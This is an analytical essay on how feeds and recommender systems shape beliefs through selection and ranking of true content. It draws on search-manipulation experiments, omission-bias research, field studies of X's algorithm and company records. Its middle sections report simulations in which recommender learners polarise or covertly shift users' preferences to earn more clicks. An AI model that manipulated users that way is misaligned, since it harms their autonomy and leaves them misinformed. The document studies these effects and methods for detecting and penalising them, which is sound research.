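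An operator who defends Feed B by saying that every report is true is reasoning like the car's seller. Rogers and colleagues also found that people judge a misleading truth more harshly when it answers a direct question. By that standard, a search engine that responds to "How much will the tram cost?" with ten favourable reports would be judged more harshly than a feed that shows the same ten unprompted.

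An initial study tested whether ordinary people can distinguish paltering from omission. After reading definitions, 100 participants classified nine examples and got 7.9 right on average. They recognised palters about as reliably as lies and omissions. But the definitions already called paltering "active" and omission "passive", so the result shows only that people can apply the distinction after it has been explained to them.

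One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who handled the data for this paper. Three of the other four authors report that she did not collect data for the six main experiments, and the fourth does not know. The same three report that she was involved in collecting data for a survey of 184 executives. The survey's results therefore deserve more caution, although Rogers has posted its data online.

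### The order of search results

Feed B shows ten reports and hides 30. A platform could instead show all 40 and put the favourable ones first. Experiments on search engines come closest to testing whether order alone can change people's minds.

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for, then researched the candidates on a mock search engine and answered again. All groups could reach the same web pages, but the engine ranked pages favouring one candidate first for some groups and last for others. Biased rankings shifted voting preferences by 20% or more.

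The shift is relative to the favoured candidate's initial support. If 50 out of 100 people support a candidate beforehand and about 70 do afterwards, the shift is about 40%, not 20%. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) found a shift of 39.0% in a replication. The paper's three experiments had 3,600 participants from 39 countries.

In some experiments, the researchers disguised the bias by raising a page that favoured the other candidate to third or fourth place. Participants then showed no awareness of the manipulation. This fits the earlier calculation that an operator can sway mildly suspicious readers more with eight favourable and two unfavourable reports than with ten favourable ones.

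The evidence on whether awareness protects people is mixed. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, a study by the same group, reports that in a large 2015 experiment, the preferences of the 8.6% of participants who noticed the bias shifted further than other people's. But these participants were not randomly assigned to notice it, and they may have read more of the top results. In the replication, which assigned warnings at random, a short warning about biased ranking reduced the shift from 39.0% to 22.1%, and a more detailed one reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating between pages that favored each candidate eliminated the shift.

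Order probably matters because people open so few results. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, another study in the series, 208 people used a biased search engine and opened an average of 4.25 results in about four minutes. Support for the candidate it favoured rose by 44.1%. People who use a ranked list this way see a small, selected sample, much as they would if the engine had filtered out the rest. When a box above the results gave a direct answer, as an AI assistant might, the shift was 48.7%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

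An independent experiment supports this. Draws and colleagues (2021), in *This Is Not What We Ordered*, showed people balanced sets of search results on five debated topics and varied how strongly the ranking favoured one side. The degree of bias did not affect how much attitudes changed. In an exploratory analysis, people seemed to move towards the majority view among the results they had examined. So the effect of ranking may depend on how much it changes what people read, and a small change in order may have no effect.

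Draws and colleagues' result also matters because much of the other evidence comes from one group, whose leader, Epstein, campaigns on the issue. *America's Digital Shield*, his 2023 testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, included an article that called for Google to make its search index public. His campaigning doesn't invalidate the experiments, but it makes independent tests more valuable.

Epstein and Robertson suggest estimating how close an election must be for search rankings to change the result. Suppose the tram vote has 100,000 voters, 80% of them are online, and a tenth of those are undecided and split evenly. That makes 8,000 undecided voters, 4,000 on each side. A 39% shift from one side to the other would make the split 5,560 to 2,440, a lead of 3,120 votes, or about 3% of all votes.

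This calculation assumes that an effect measured within minutes would last until polling day. It also assumes that voters would see little else that could undo it, although in a real campaign opponents of the tram would put up posters and talk to their neighbours. Participants in these experiments had one source and a task that gave them a reason to use it, whereas someone reading a feed can ignore posts about the tram, look elsewhere or ask a friend.

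A feed might also have less influence than a search engine. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, from the same group, suggests that people learn to trust high-ranking results because the top result is usually right when they look up simple facts. A feed doesn't train its users this way. But people see a feed over and over, and *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content increases the shift. An experiment with several exposures is very different from months of ordinary use, which researchers can study only on working platforms.

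### True stories seen by millions

A selection of true stories can do more harm than lies if enough people see it. *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) compared the two by combining experiments with records of what Facebook users saw in early 2021.

In the experiments, which had 18,725 participants in total, they showed people headlines about COVID-19 vaccines and measured how willing people were to get vaccinated. Headlines suggesting that vaccines were harmful reduced willingness, and the effect did not depend only on whether they were false. The researchers then used ratings by ordinary people and machine learning to predict the effect of 13,206 links, and combined the predictions with the number of times people had seen each link:

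average effect per user = Σ (predicted effect of one view × number of views) / number of users

Fact-checkers had flagged some of the links as false or misleading. On average, viewing a flagged link reduced willingness to get vaccinated more than viewing an unflagged link about vaccines. But flagged links had about 8.7 million views among roughly 233 million US users, or one view for every 27 users. One unflagged story, about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after his vaccination, had about 55 million views. Allen and colleagues estimate that flagged links lowered users' willingness to get vaccinated by an average of 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged sceptical links lowered it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

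The estimate treats a view in a fast-moving feed like a view in a survey, where participants have to look at the headline. It also adds up the effects of repeated views, though the tenth story about a vaccine death may change fewer minds than the first. These assumptions probably affect the total more than the ratio, since they apply to both kinds of link. But the ratio would be wrong if people scroll past one kind faster than the other. Fact-checkers never examined most links, so an unflagged story could be false, although some of the most widely viewed stories were accurate.

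Facebook's view counts don't show why people saw these stories. Newspapers published them, friends shared them, and Facebook's software ranked them, so the 2.28 points are not the effect of ranking alone. Isolating that effect would require knowing what users would have seen in a different feed. The estimate does show that a platform can remove every falsehood it finds and still leave most of the harm to people's beliefs.

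### Blame for the chooser

People often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful omission, a pattern psychologists call omission bias. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, asked people about a tennis player, John, who wants to make his opponent ill before a match. John knows the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the house salad dressing. In one version John recommends the dressing. In another the opponent orders it himself, and John says nothing. Many participants judged John's behaviour worse when he recommended the dressing, although he wanted the same result in both versions.

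Feed B resembles the recommendation because the operator shows ten reports to a reader who did not ask for them. If people judge platforms as they judge John, the operator will get less blame by describing the feed as a failure to show the other 30. Cushman and colleagues found that moral appraisal affects what people call an act, which suggests that this description would work best on readers who don't already dislike the operator's motive.

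The executives in Rogers and colleagues' survey did not follow the usual pattern when judging themselves. About 32% thought they had been honest when they misled people with true statements, but only 23% thought so when they misled by omission. Perhaps having said something true gives people a better excuse than having said nothing. This is the survey whose data Gino helped to collect, and the executives had an obvious interest in defending themselves.

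These studies all concern people who know what they are hiding from a particular person. A platform that promotes a post, leaves it up or hides it may never have considered the reader, and people may not excuse software for the same reasons they excuse John. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same ten tram reports and telling some that the operator promoted the favourable reports and others that it hid the unfavourable ones.

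Even a clear difference in blame would not settle whether the recommendation was morally worse. Spranca and colleagues call the pattern a bias because John's intention and the outcome are the same in both versions. But on Foot's account, participants were right to treat the recommendation as worse.

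## Whether feeds are built to change their users: models, code and company records

The operator of Feed B picks reports to win a vote. On most large platforms nobody picks the items by hand, and the staff may not care what users believe. The software could still learn to select items for their effect on people, if changing people raises the score it learns from. Researchers have produced this result in simulations since 2020. The evidence from working platforms consists mostly of released code and company documents, and far more of it concerns holding attention than changing beliefs.

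### Four features of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that covertly subverts another person's power to decide. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions. Feed B fits this account well. Its readers see the ten reports but not the rule that chose them, and Enke's experiments suggest that many people forget about evidence they can't see. Feed C's readers can't see its rule either, but nobody is targeting that weakness.

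*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects to this account on the grounds that some manipulation is open, such as a guilt trip. *Autonomy and online manipulation* replies to Susser and colleagues that someone can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous. On that view, showing that a feed manipulates its readers doesn't show that they have lost any autonomy, and the loss would need its own empirical test.

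Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wanted an account that also covers software whose designers never meant to manipulate anyone. They describe manipulation by four features. Applied to the tram feeds, the features look like this:

| Feature | Meaning | Feed B | Feed C | Feed D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Changing people raises the system's reward | Yes, for the operator | Only if later clicks count | None |
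| Intent | The system, in effect, plans around the change | Yes, the operator's | Not if it predicts only the next click | None |
| Covertness | People are unaware of how the system is trying to change them | High, unless the operator discloses the rule | The rule is obscure, but it isn't trying to change anyone | Low |
| Harm | People end up worse off | Depends on the baseline | Same as B | Same as B |

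Intent matters because an incentive is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on an incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by a fluke. Carroll and colleagues report Henry Ashton's definition, under which a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Feed C's software can observe clicks but not opinions about trams, so it intends only the clicks under this definition, as it does under Ward and colleagues' test.

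A less demanding standard, which they attribute to the philosopher Marcia Baron, requires only that someone pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. The staff behind Feed C could meet that standard without wanting to change anyone's mind, as long as they knew what the feed might be doing and did not care.

Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a feed changed them may lead them to say yes, and because people can be unaware of different things: the ranking rule, how the company trained it, or that software is choosing at all. Carroll and colleagues argue that an influence is persuasion if the person knows about it and accepts it. Someone can still manipulate you by selecting true statements, for example by telling you about recent crashes to keep you off a plane.

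Judging whether a feed harms its users also requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues ask whether the comparison should be a random feed, a newest-first feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all.

Calling all intentional influence manipulation would avoid the problem, but the term would then cover software that chooses the order of maths exercises, which has an incentive to change what students believe and would be useless without it.

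### Learners that gain by changing their audience

A recommender can predict clicks more accurately if it learns more about its users or if they become easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when software will improve its predictions by making users more predictable. Software that changes the data it receives isn't always bad. A working collision warning does this because drivers brake in response.

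Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present from one that a learner can detect. If readers who like the tram click more predictably, there is an incentive to make readers like the tram. Software trained only on the next click cannot detect this incentive, because the benefit comes later. They call such an incentive hidden, and worry that an apparently harmless change to the training method could reveal it to the learner.

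They tested this with a simple game. In each round, a program either cooperates or defects. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now and gains one point in the next round. A program that always cooperates averages 0 points a round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. But a program that learns only from the current round should defect, since defecting always scores higher in that round. For a feed, cooperating would mean giving up some clicks today to have a more predictable reader tomorrow.

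Ordinary learners almost always defected, as their designers would want. The researchers then added population-based training, a common method that trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned only from the current round. But a program that had cooperated in the previous round had an extra point when the method compared them, so the method kept copying the cooperators.

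A second set of tests showed that the failure can occur without this outer layer. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, failed in three of five runs even though it gave no weight to future rewards. A program that cooperates now was probably cooperating just before, so cooperation tends to coincide with good scores, and the method's estimates wrongly credited cooperation with those scores.

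The same paper includes a toy news service, in which readers become more interested in whatever topic they are shown and use the service more if they like the top article. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy rose sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically narrowed to a single type of reader. The extra drift appeared only with recommenders that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly.

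The simulation shows that the training method can change how much of the available drift the software exploits. Krueger and colleagues emphasise that they built the drift into this world, so the simulation can't show that real readers behave this way. They also tried moving each program between separate audiences, so that it wouldn't benefit from its own investments. This worked well in the simple game but not in the news service.

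Companies run a similar outer loop by hand when they train a ranking model, test it on users, keep the versions that raise their metrics and start again. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could push a platform towards long-term manipulation even if every model it trains optimizes only for short-term results. Suppose the operator of Feed C tries 20 ranking rules for six months each and keeps the one with the most clicks. If one rule happened to turn its readers into tram enthusiasts who click on everything about trams, the operator might well keep that rule. Nobody would have intended this, and the rule would contain no reference to opinions.

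### A recommender that polarises people in order to please them

Software that plans ahead doesn't need such an outer loop. Reinforcement learning trains a program to maximise its total reward over many steps, so it can learn to take a lower reward now for a higher one later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, drew a causal diagram of such a recommender. In one path, the recommendation leads to a click, which is what the designers want. In another, the recommendation affects the user's opinions, which then affect later clicks.

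"User tampering" is called learnable if the software can gain reward by influencing users' opinions. The software exploits it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations didn't affect opinions. This definition is useful because it can be applied without judging whether a change was harmful or attributing intentions to the software, though it requires simulating a world that nobody can observe.

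In their own simulation, Kasirzadeh and Evans had a recommender make 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two types. Seeing articles from the opposing side gradually made users more likely to click on their own side's, up to a maximum of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans took this effect, in a much simplified form, from research on social media users by Christopher Bail and colleagues.

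The software learned a strategy with three phases. It first showed left-wing users some centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their preferences. In roughly the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. By the second half, these users had moved further to the left, and it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse to right-wing users. It left centrists alone, since it could gain nothing by changing them. It used the same strategy on new users with different profiles.

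This can increase total clicks. If the strong left user's preferences didn't change, showing them 30 left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that showing eight right-wing articles first raises the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing one to 75%. The eight would get 0.8 clicks on average and the remaining 22 would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The advantage in the actual simulation was much less clear. A crude rule that recommended at random for the first third of the run and then stuck with the most successful source earned a similar reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this more worrying, because the software kept converging on the polarising strategy when a safer one would have done about as well. But the similar reward also means that a company could give up tampering without losing much reward, at least under conditions like those simulated.

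An auditor who checked the feed during the middle phase would see left-wing users getting plenty of right-wing articles, and might praise the platform for its diversity. A version of Feed C that worked like this could show tram supporters several of the unfavourable reports, and do so because the reports annoy them.

### Measuring a shift against a random feed

Russell, who had warned about such recommenders, then worked with other researchers to try to detect these shifts before a company releases a recommender. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen. The model estimates how preferences change, so it can predict how they would change under a recommender that nobody has used yet.

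To judge the predicted change, the method needs a shift that people would consider safe. Ideally this would be how preferences would develop if the user could see and process everything available. Since nobody can do that, the researchers used a feed of random items, and they also compared users with their own starting preferences. They measured the difference as follows:

D = Σ E[ x · u(new feed) − x · u(safe) ]

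Here x is the item the user chose under the new feed, and u is the user's preferences, either as the new feed shaped them or as they would have been under the safe shift. The inner product x · u measures how much a user with those preferences enjoys the item. D is large if users enjoy what they now choose but would have had little interest in it under the safe shift.

In simulated experiments, they compared three recommenders: a short-sighted one, one trained by reinforcement learning, and one trained the same way but with a penalty for unsafe shifts.

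| Recommender | Value by the preferences it produced | Value by starting preferences | Value by preferences under a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender scores best on the usual measure, which counts only users' current engagement. Yet their eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by the preferences they started with. The short-sighted recommender pushed users in the same direction, though not as far. The penalty largely solved the problem in this simulation, but engagement fell by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe such losses as slight, but a company might consider a drop of this size large.

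These numbers come from training directly on the simulated users. When the researchers instead trained the recommenders on their learned model, as a company would have to, the penalised version still did much better. They chose a setting where a long-term recommender would gain by changing preferences, and they warn that this isn't true of every real setting.

In the tram example, the random feed is Feed A. The method would flag B, C and D equally because they show the same ten reports. It uses no evidence about the operators' motives, which helps in finding feeds that change people but not in finding out who meant to change them. The result also depends on which reports are in the pool. If campaigners flooded the site until 35 of 40 reports favoured the tram, readers of a random feed would also drift towards the tram, and the method would count that drift as natural.

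### Taking away the reason to change people

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) tried to remove the incentive to change users without deciding which preferences are good. They call a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what one wants for it and easy to do damage by deliberately influencing it. The software should still please users, but it should get no credit for pleasing them through changes to the delicate part.

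Their simplest illustration has a robot fetching an ice cream. The short path is worth 10 points but a person is standing on it, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. Under the new objective, the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the robot takes the short path. (It doesn't help the person out, which is a separate matter.)

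For a feed, the objective becomes:

value of a = expected clicks, given feed a and the preferences the reader would have had under a default feed

Suppose a favourable tram report has a 5.0% chance of a click today, and reading it raises the chance of a click on another favourable report tomorrow from 5.0% to 6.0%. An unfavourable report has a 5.2% chance today and leaves tomorrow's chance at 5.0%. A long-term recommender compares 5.0 + 6.0 = 11.0 with 5.2 + 5.0 = 10.2 and shows the favourable report. The path-specific objective counts tomorrow's chance as 5.0% in both cases, so a recommender using it compares 10.0 with 10.2 and shows the unfavourable report.

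The method would not change the original Feed C. Its favourable reports are chosen on today's clicks alone, at 5.1% against 5.0%, so there is no incentive to remove. All ten reports would still be favourable, and readers would get the same impression.

Farquhar and colleagues found something similar when they tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' news service. The method slowed the drift in readers' interests without much loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because readers in that simulation always become more interested in what they see. Removing the incentive makes a system safe only if its accidental effects are harmless, which they say is hard to prove. For effects over more than one step, designers can't get the numbers the method needs from experiments alone, so they have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

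This method separates aim from effect more clearly than any of the philosophical tests. An engineer could use it to guarantee that software is not optimized to change anyone's mind about the tram, but the software could still change minds. Whether that guarantee would satisfy the reader depends on whether they objected to being steered or to ending up misinformed.

### What later work changed

In all the simulations from 2020 to 2022, users were passive. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less when they notice their opinions drifting. An opinion is a number from −1 to 1. After each click, it becomes a weighted average of the user's original opinion, the current opinions of people they know and the position of the recommended item. If the user doesn't click, the item drops out of the average.

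Suppose a neutral reader with no social network gives their original opinion a weight of 0.5, their current opinion 0.2 and the feed 0.3. If the feed always recommends the most favourable position, 1, and the reader always clicks, their opinion settles at 0.375. If they then stop clicking, it falls to about 0.11 after one step and 0.03 after two. In the model, a reader who clicks less whenever their opinion drifts beyond some limit can eventually escape the feed's direct influence, though friends who still click may pass on some of its effect.

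The model's results are hopeful partly because it assumes that people return towards their original opinion whenever the feed stops influencing them, and that they can see how far they have moved. Readers of Feed B who don't realise that anything is missing have no reason to think they are drifting. The platform in the model is rewarded for clicks, so it benefits when users don't notice the drift.

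In 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues described a recommender and its user as a control system. The recommended content y is an input that changes the user's internal state x, so the user's next state is f(x, y). The user's behaviour is the output, which the recommender uses to choose the next input. Any recommender that learns from behaviour is therefore part of a loop that can change people, whether or not anyone designed it to control them. De Pasquale and colleagues note that engineers have not traditionally designed recommenders as controllers.

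Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that major platforms such as Facebook had already begun to integrate reinforcement learning, and Carroll, Dragan and colleagues cited work by YouTube and Meta. According to De Pasquale and colleagues, however, these methods remain largely experimental and platforms don't yet use them widely. Both claims could be true, since a company can use a method in one product without using it to rank its main feed. The slower loop of testing and retraining is ordinary practice, but the most alarming simulations involve software that plans ahead, and there is little public evidence that the largest feeds work that way.

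### Published objectives and weights

X's released code is the most direct evidence of what a large feed rewards. In the notes Twitter published with its 2023 code, a like added half a point to a post's score, a reply that the post's author then engaged with added 75, and a report subtracted 369. A 1% chance of such a reply thus added more to the score than a certain like. Even after the August 2026 changes, the weighted sum X uses to score posts has no term for what readers come to believe.

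This makes X's feed look like Feed C, but the likeness isn't proof, because a formula that counts only behaviour can still favour posts that change people, as the simulations showed. To check for that, outsiders would need the trained prediction model and records of how users changed. Carroll and colleagues complained that the 2023 release left out the model's internal parameters, which they considered the most important component for an audit of manipulation.

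YouTube also targeted user behaviour when it moved from clicks to watch time. Gamba and colleagues note that it adopted session length as a target at the same time. A click shows that someone chose a video, while targeting session length rewards whatever keeps them on the site afterwards. In 2016, YouTube's engineers described training neural networks on what people watched. Researchers still disagree about whether watch time reflects satisfaction or whether targeting it promotes videos that people find hard to stop watching and later regret.

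Some platforms have considered optimising for longer-term measures, partly to reduce clickbait. Carroll and colleagues call this ironic, because a system that optimises over months has more opportunity to change its users than one that optimises for the next click. Such changes are also harder to spot than a misleading headline.

Facebook's internal documents are the clearest record of staff learning about a side effect of ranking. In 2018 the company began to rank posts for what it called meaningful social interactions. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2021, from internal documents, that a like earned one point, an emoji reaction five and a significant comment 30. Four people arguing under a post, each leaving one significant comment, would have outweighed a hundred who liked it. Hagey and Horwitz also reported that staff warned that the change was rewarding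 outrage, and that political parties in Europe told the company the change was pushing them towards more negative messages.

Facebook eventually changed some of the weights. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post that it cut the weight of the angry reaction in stages, from five points to zero in September 2020. The feed resembled C as first described until the warnings, and after them it resembled a version of C whose operators knew what it did. The documents don't show that anyone at Facebook wanted angrier users, but Baron's standard of recklessness doesn't require that.

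### Documents about holding attention

The records disclosed in recent lawsuits mostly concern how long people stay on the platforms. In November 2025, a court filing by US school districts and other plaintiffs became public in a case against Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube. It quoted a Meta researcher who had called Instagram a drug and compared the staff to pushers. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, a lawyer showed Mark Zuckerberg his own emails from 2014 and 2015, which set goals for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps. Zuckerberg testified that the company had since changed its approach.

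A filing of this kind is a selection of true items made by people who want to win the case, and Meta objected that the plaintiffs had cherry-picked quotations. A joke between two researchers is weak evidence of what a company intended, while goals that executives set for their staff are much stronger evidence.

In February 2026, the European Commission made a similar complaint about design, announcing preliminary findings that TikTok had breached the Digital Services Act through features including infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and its highly personalised recommender. TikTok rejected the findings. Such findings set out the Commission's case so that the company can reply, and they don't establish a breach. The Commission accused TikTok of failing to deal properly with the risk of compulsive use, a risk that doesn't depend on the videos' content or on what viewers come to believe.

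Holding people's attention can wrong them even if it doesn't change their opinions. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) argues that engaging recommendations manipulate users into staying when they don't want to. Missing the laundry because of a feed is trivial, but over time the loss can add up to years. The paper also argues that software can take its intention from its designer, and that the test might be whether someone could have foreseen the harm, as in negligence law. That test would cover a company whose designers wanted only longer sessions.

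One could test for this kind of manipulation by asking users what they want. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and have the recommender take the answer into account. Someone who says five hours and spends 30 can complain without comparing the feed to a baseline. Questions like this wouldn't reveal what is wrong with Feed B, because its readers may spend exactly as long as they intended and still leave with a false impression of the tram.

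A feed designed to hold attention can still change people's beliefs if changing them makes people stay longer. But to show this about a particular feed, one would need evidence that its software or managers had found this connection. The weights, emails and findings above don't provide that evidence, so they describe versions of Feed C.

The closest published match to Feed B is an experiment Facebook ran in January 2012, which Carroll and colleagues cite as an example of a recommender altering moods. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock described it in 2014. For a week, the company withheld some of friends' emotionally positive posts from one group of users and some of the negative ones from another, to see whether the users' own posts would change. They changed very slightly. Every post was genuine, but the researchers chose which posts remained in order to influence the people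 reading them. They noted that users could still find the missing posts by visiting their friends' pages.

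## Field studies of engagement ranking on working platforms

Ranking weights and internal documents show what a company rewards, but they don't show how a feed affects the people who read it. To measure that, researchers have to change the feed for randomly chosen users and compare them with the rest. According to CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), a commentary from a research centre at New York University, such experiments generally require the platform's collaboration, which is rare. Several teams have run them without it, for example by paying people to change a setting or install browser software that reorders their feed.

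### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between the ranked For You feed and a newest-first feed called Following. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 active users in the United States to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks between July and September 2023.

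Three quarters of the participants had been using the ranked feed and a quarter had been using newest-first, so the study was effectively two experiments. In one, 1,206 newest-first users either kept that feed or switched to the ranked one. In the other, 3,759 ranked-feed users either kept that feed or switched to newest-first. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals for the significant results and for engagement.

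| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | +0.01, not significant |
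| All questions on policy and current news | +0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | +0.02, not significant |
| Party loyalty and dislike of the other party | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. About 25% of those who switched the algorithm on considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the newest-first feed.

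A significant result in one experiment and an insignificant result in another don't prove that the two effects differ, because the second experiment may have failed to detect a real effect. That probably didn't happen here. If switching the ranking off had undone the shift, the combined measure would have moved by −0.12. The reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a reversal of that size.

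The two experiments involved different people, however. Users who had chosen newest-first were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics and got similar results, but they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they didn't measure, such as a desire for control. Nobody switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the study doesn't directly test whether switching it off restores the earlier state.

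One reason it might not is that people who switch the algorithm off keep following the accounts they found through it. Among newest-first users who let the researchers see which accounts they followed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't. When Gauthier and colleagues looked at what each person's newest-first feed would contain after the seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher (2.6 to 15.5) for people who had used the ranked feed.

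This matters for Feed D, which shows the latest posts from followed accounts. If a reader found and followed the tram's supporters through Feed C, Feed D will keep showing their posts after the operator abandons click ranking. The reader had some part in this result by pressing the follow button, but chose from the accounts that Feed C had shown.

The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to test this reliably. The results are also specific to X in the summer of 2023, and X can change its ranking at any time without telling researchers.

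### What engagement ranking puts in front of people

Some of Gauthier and colleagues' participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. This gave 268,532 posts for each type of feed, which the researchers sorted by political leaning and type of account.

| Posts | Newest-first feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
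| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| Average number of likes | 2,781 | 13,212 |

Users who switched to the ranked feed moved in a conservative direction, even though liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones by about two to one in both feeds. The switch gave them a larger increase in conservative posts than in liberal ones. The balance of posts in a feed therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will affect someone who was reading something else before.

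This tilt may predate Elon Musk's purchase of the company the previous year. Gauthier and colleagues point out that an earlier study found Twitter's algorithm already prioritising right-wing content after its introduction in 2016. The tilt could therefore be a by-product of engagement optimisation, as in Feed C. The feed's contents can't show whether it is, because Feed B and Feed C look the same from outside.

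Ranking also changed the tone of what people read. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared the same two kinds of feed on Twitter in February 2023. For each of 806 US users, the researchers collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

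Tweets from the ranked feed expressed more anger than the newest-first tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers also felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets, by 0.17. All three differences had p-values below 0.001. Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

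Participants answered immediately after each tweet, so these results concern passing reactions. Milli and colleagues say it is unclear whether such reactions add up to a lasting change in attitudes. Participants also read every tweet they had to rate, whereas someone scrolling through a feed would skip many.

### What people click on and what they say they want

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking gives people what they want, as a platform might argue in its defense. They asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Overall, participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher than the newest-first ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.022), but they rated ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than newest-first political tweets (p = 0.005). Twitter's own tests had found that people spend more time on the platform with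 the ranked feed, so time spent is a doubtful sign that people want the political posts they get.

The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each participant most wanted. It contained less anger and hostility than the ranked feed, mostly because it left out tweets by the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the participant's opponents were about as common as in the ranked feed.

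A tram supporter who could order a feed this way might ask for something close to ten favourable reports. That selection would be much harder to call an intrusion than Feed B, because the supporter requested it. The supporter could still get the same false impression of the other 30 reports.

Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. With a larger pool, people might have asked for polite tweets from opponents. In a variant of the third feed, the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets instead of at random. This greatly reduced attacks on opponents without giving people more tweets from their own side.

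### Choosing the comparison feed

Both teams compared X's ranked feed with newest-first order, so they measured the difference between two feeds. In the tram example, an experiment that moved readers between Feed C and Feed D would find no effect on their opinions, because both feeds show the same ten reports. An experiment that compared Feed C with Feed A would find that C raises trusting readers' average confidence in the tram from 50% to about 90%. Both findings would be correct, but "click ranking doesn't change minds" would be a bad summary of the first.

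Newest-first feeds are a popular baseline for judging ranked feeds because platforms have used them and users can often select them, but ranking also affects what appears in them. People follow accounts that ranking has shown them, as they did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment. Writers may also learn to produce the kinds of posts that ranking promotes, and Milli and colleagues point out that these posts then appear in the newest-first feed too. Both processes make the two feeds more alike, so comparing them could understate ranking's influence.

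Most experiments also change the feed for only a small number of people. If a whole city moved from Feed C to Feed A, opponents of the tram would get more readers and might write more. Experiments on individual readers can't detect that change, because the pool of reports stays the same.

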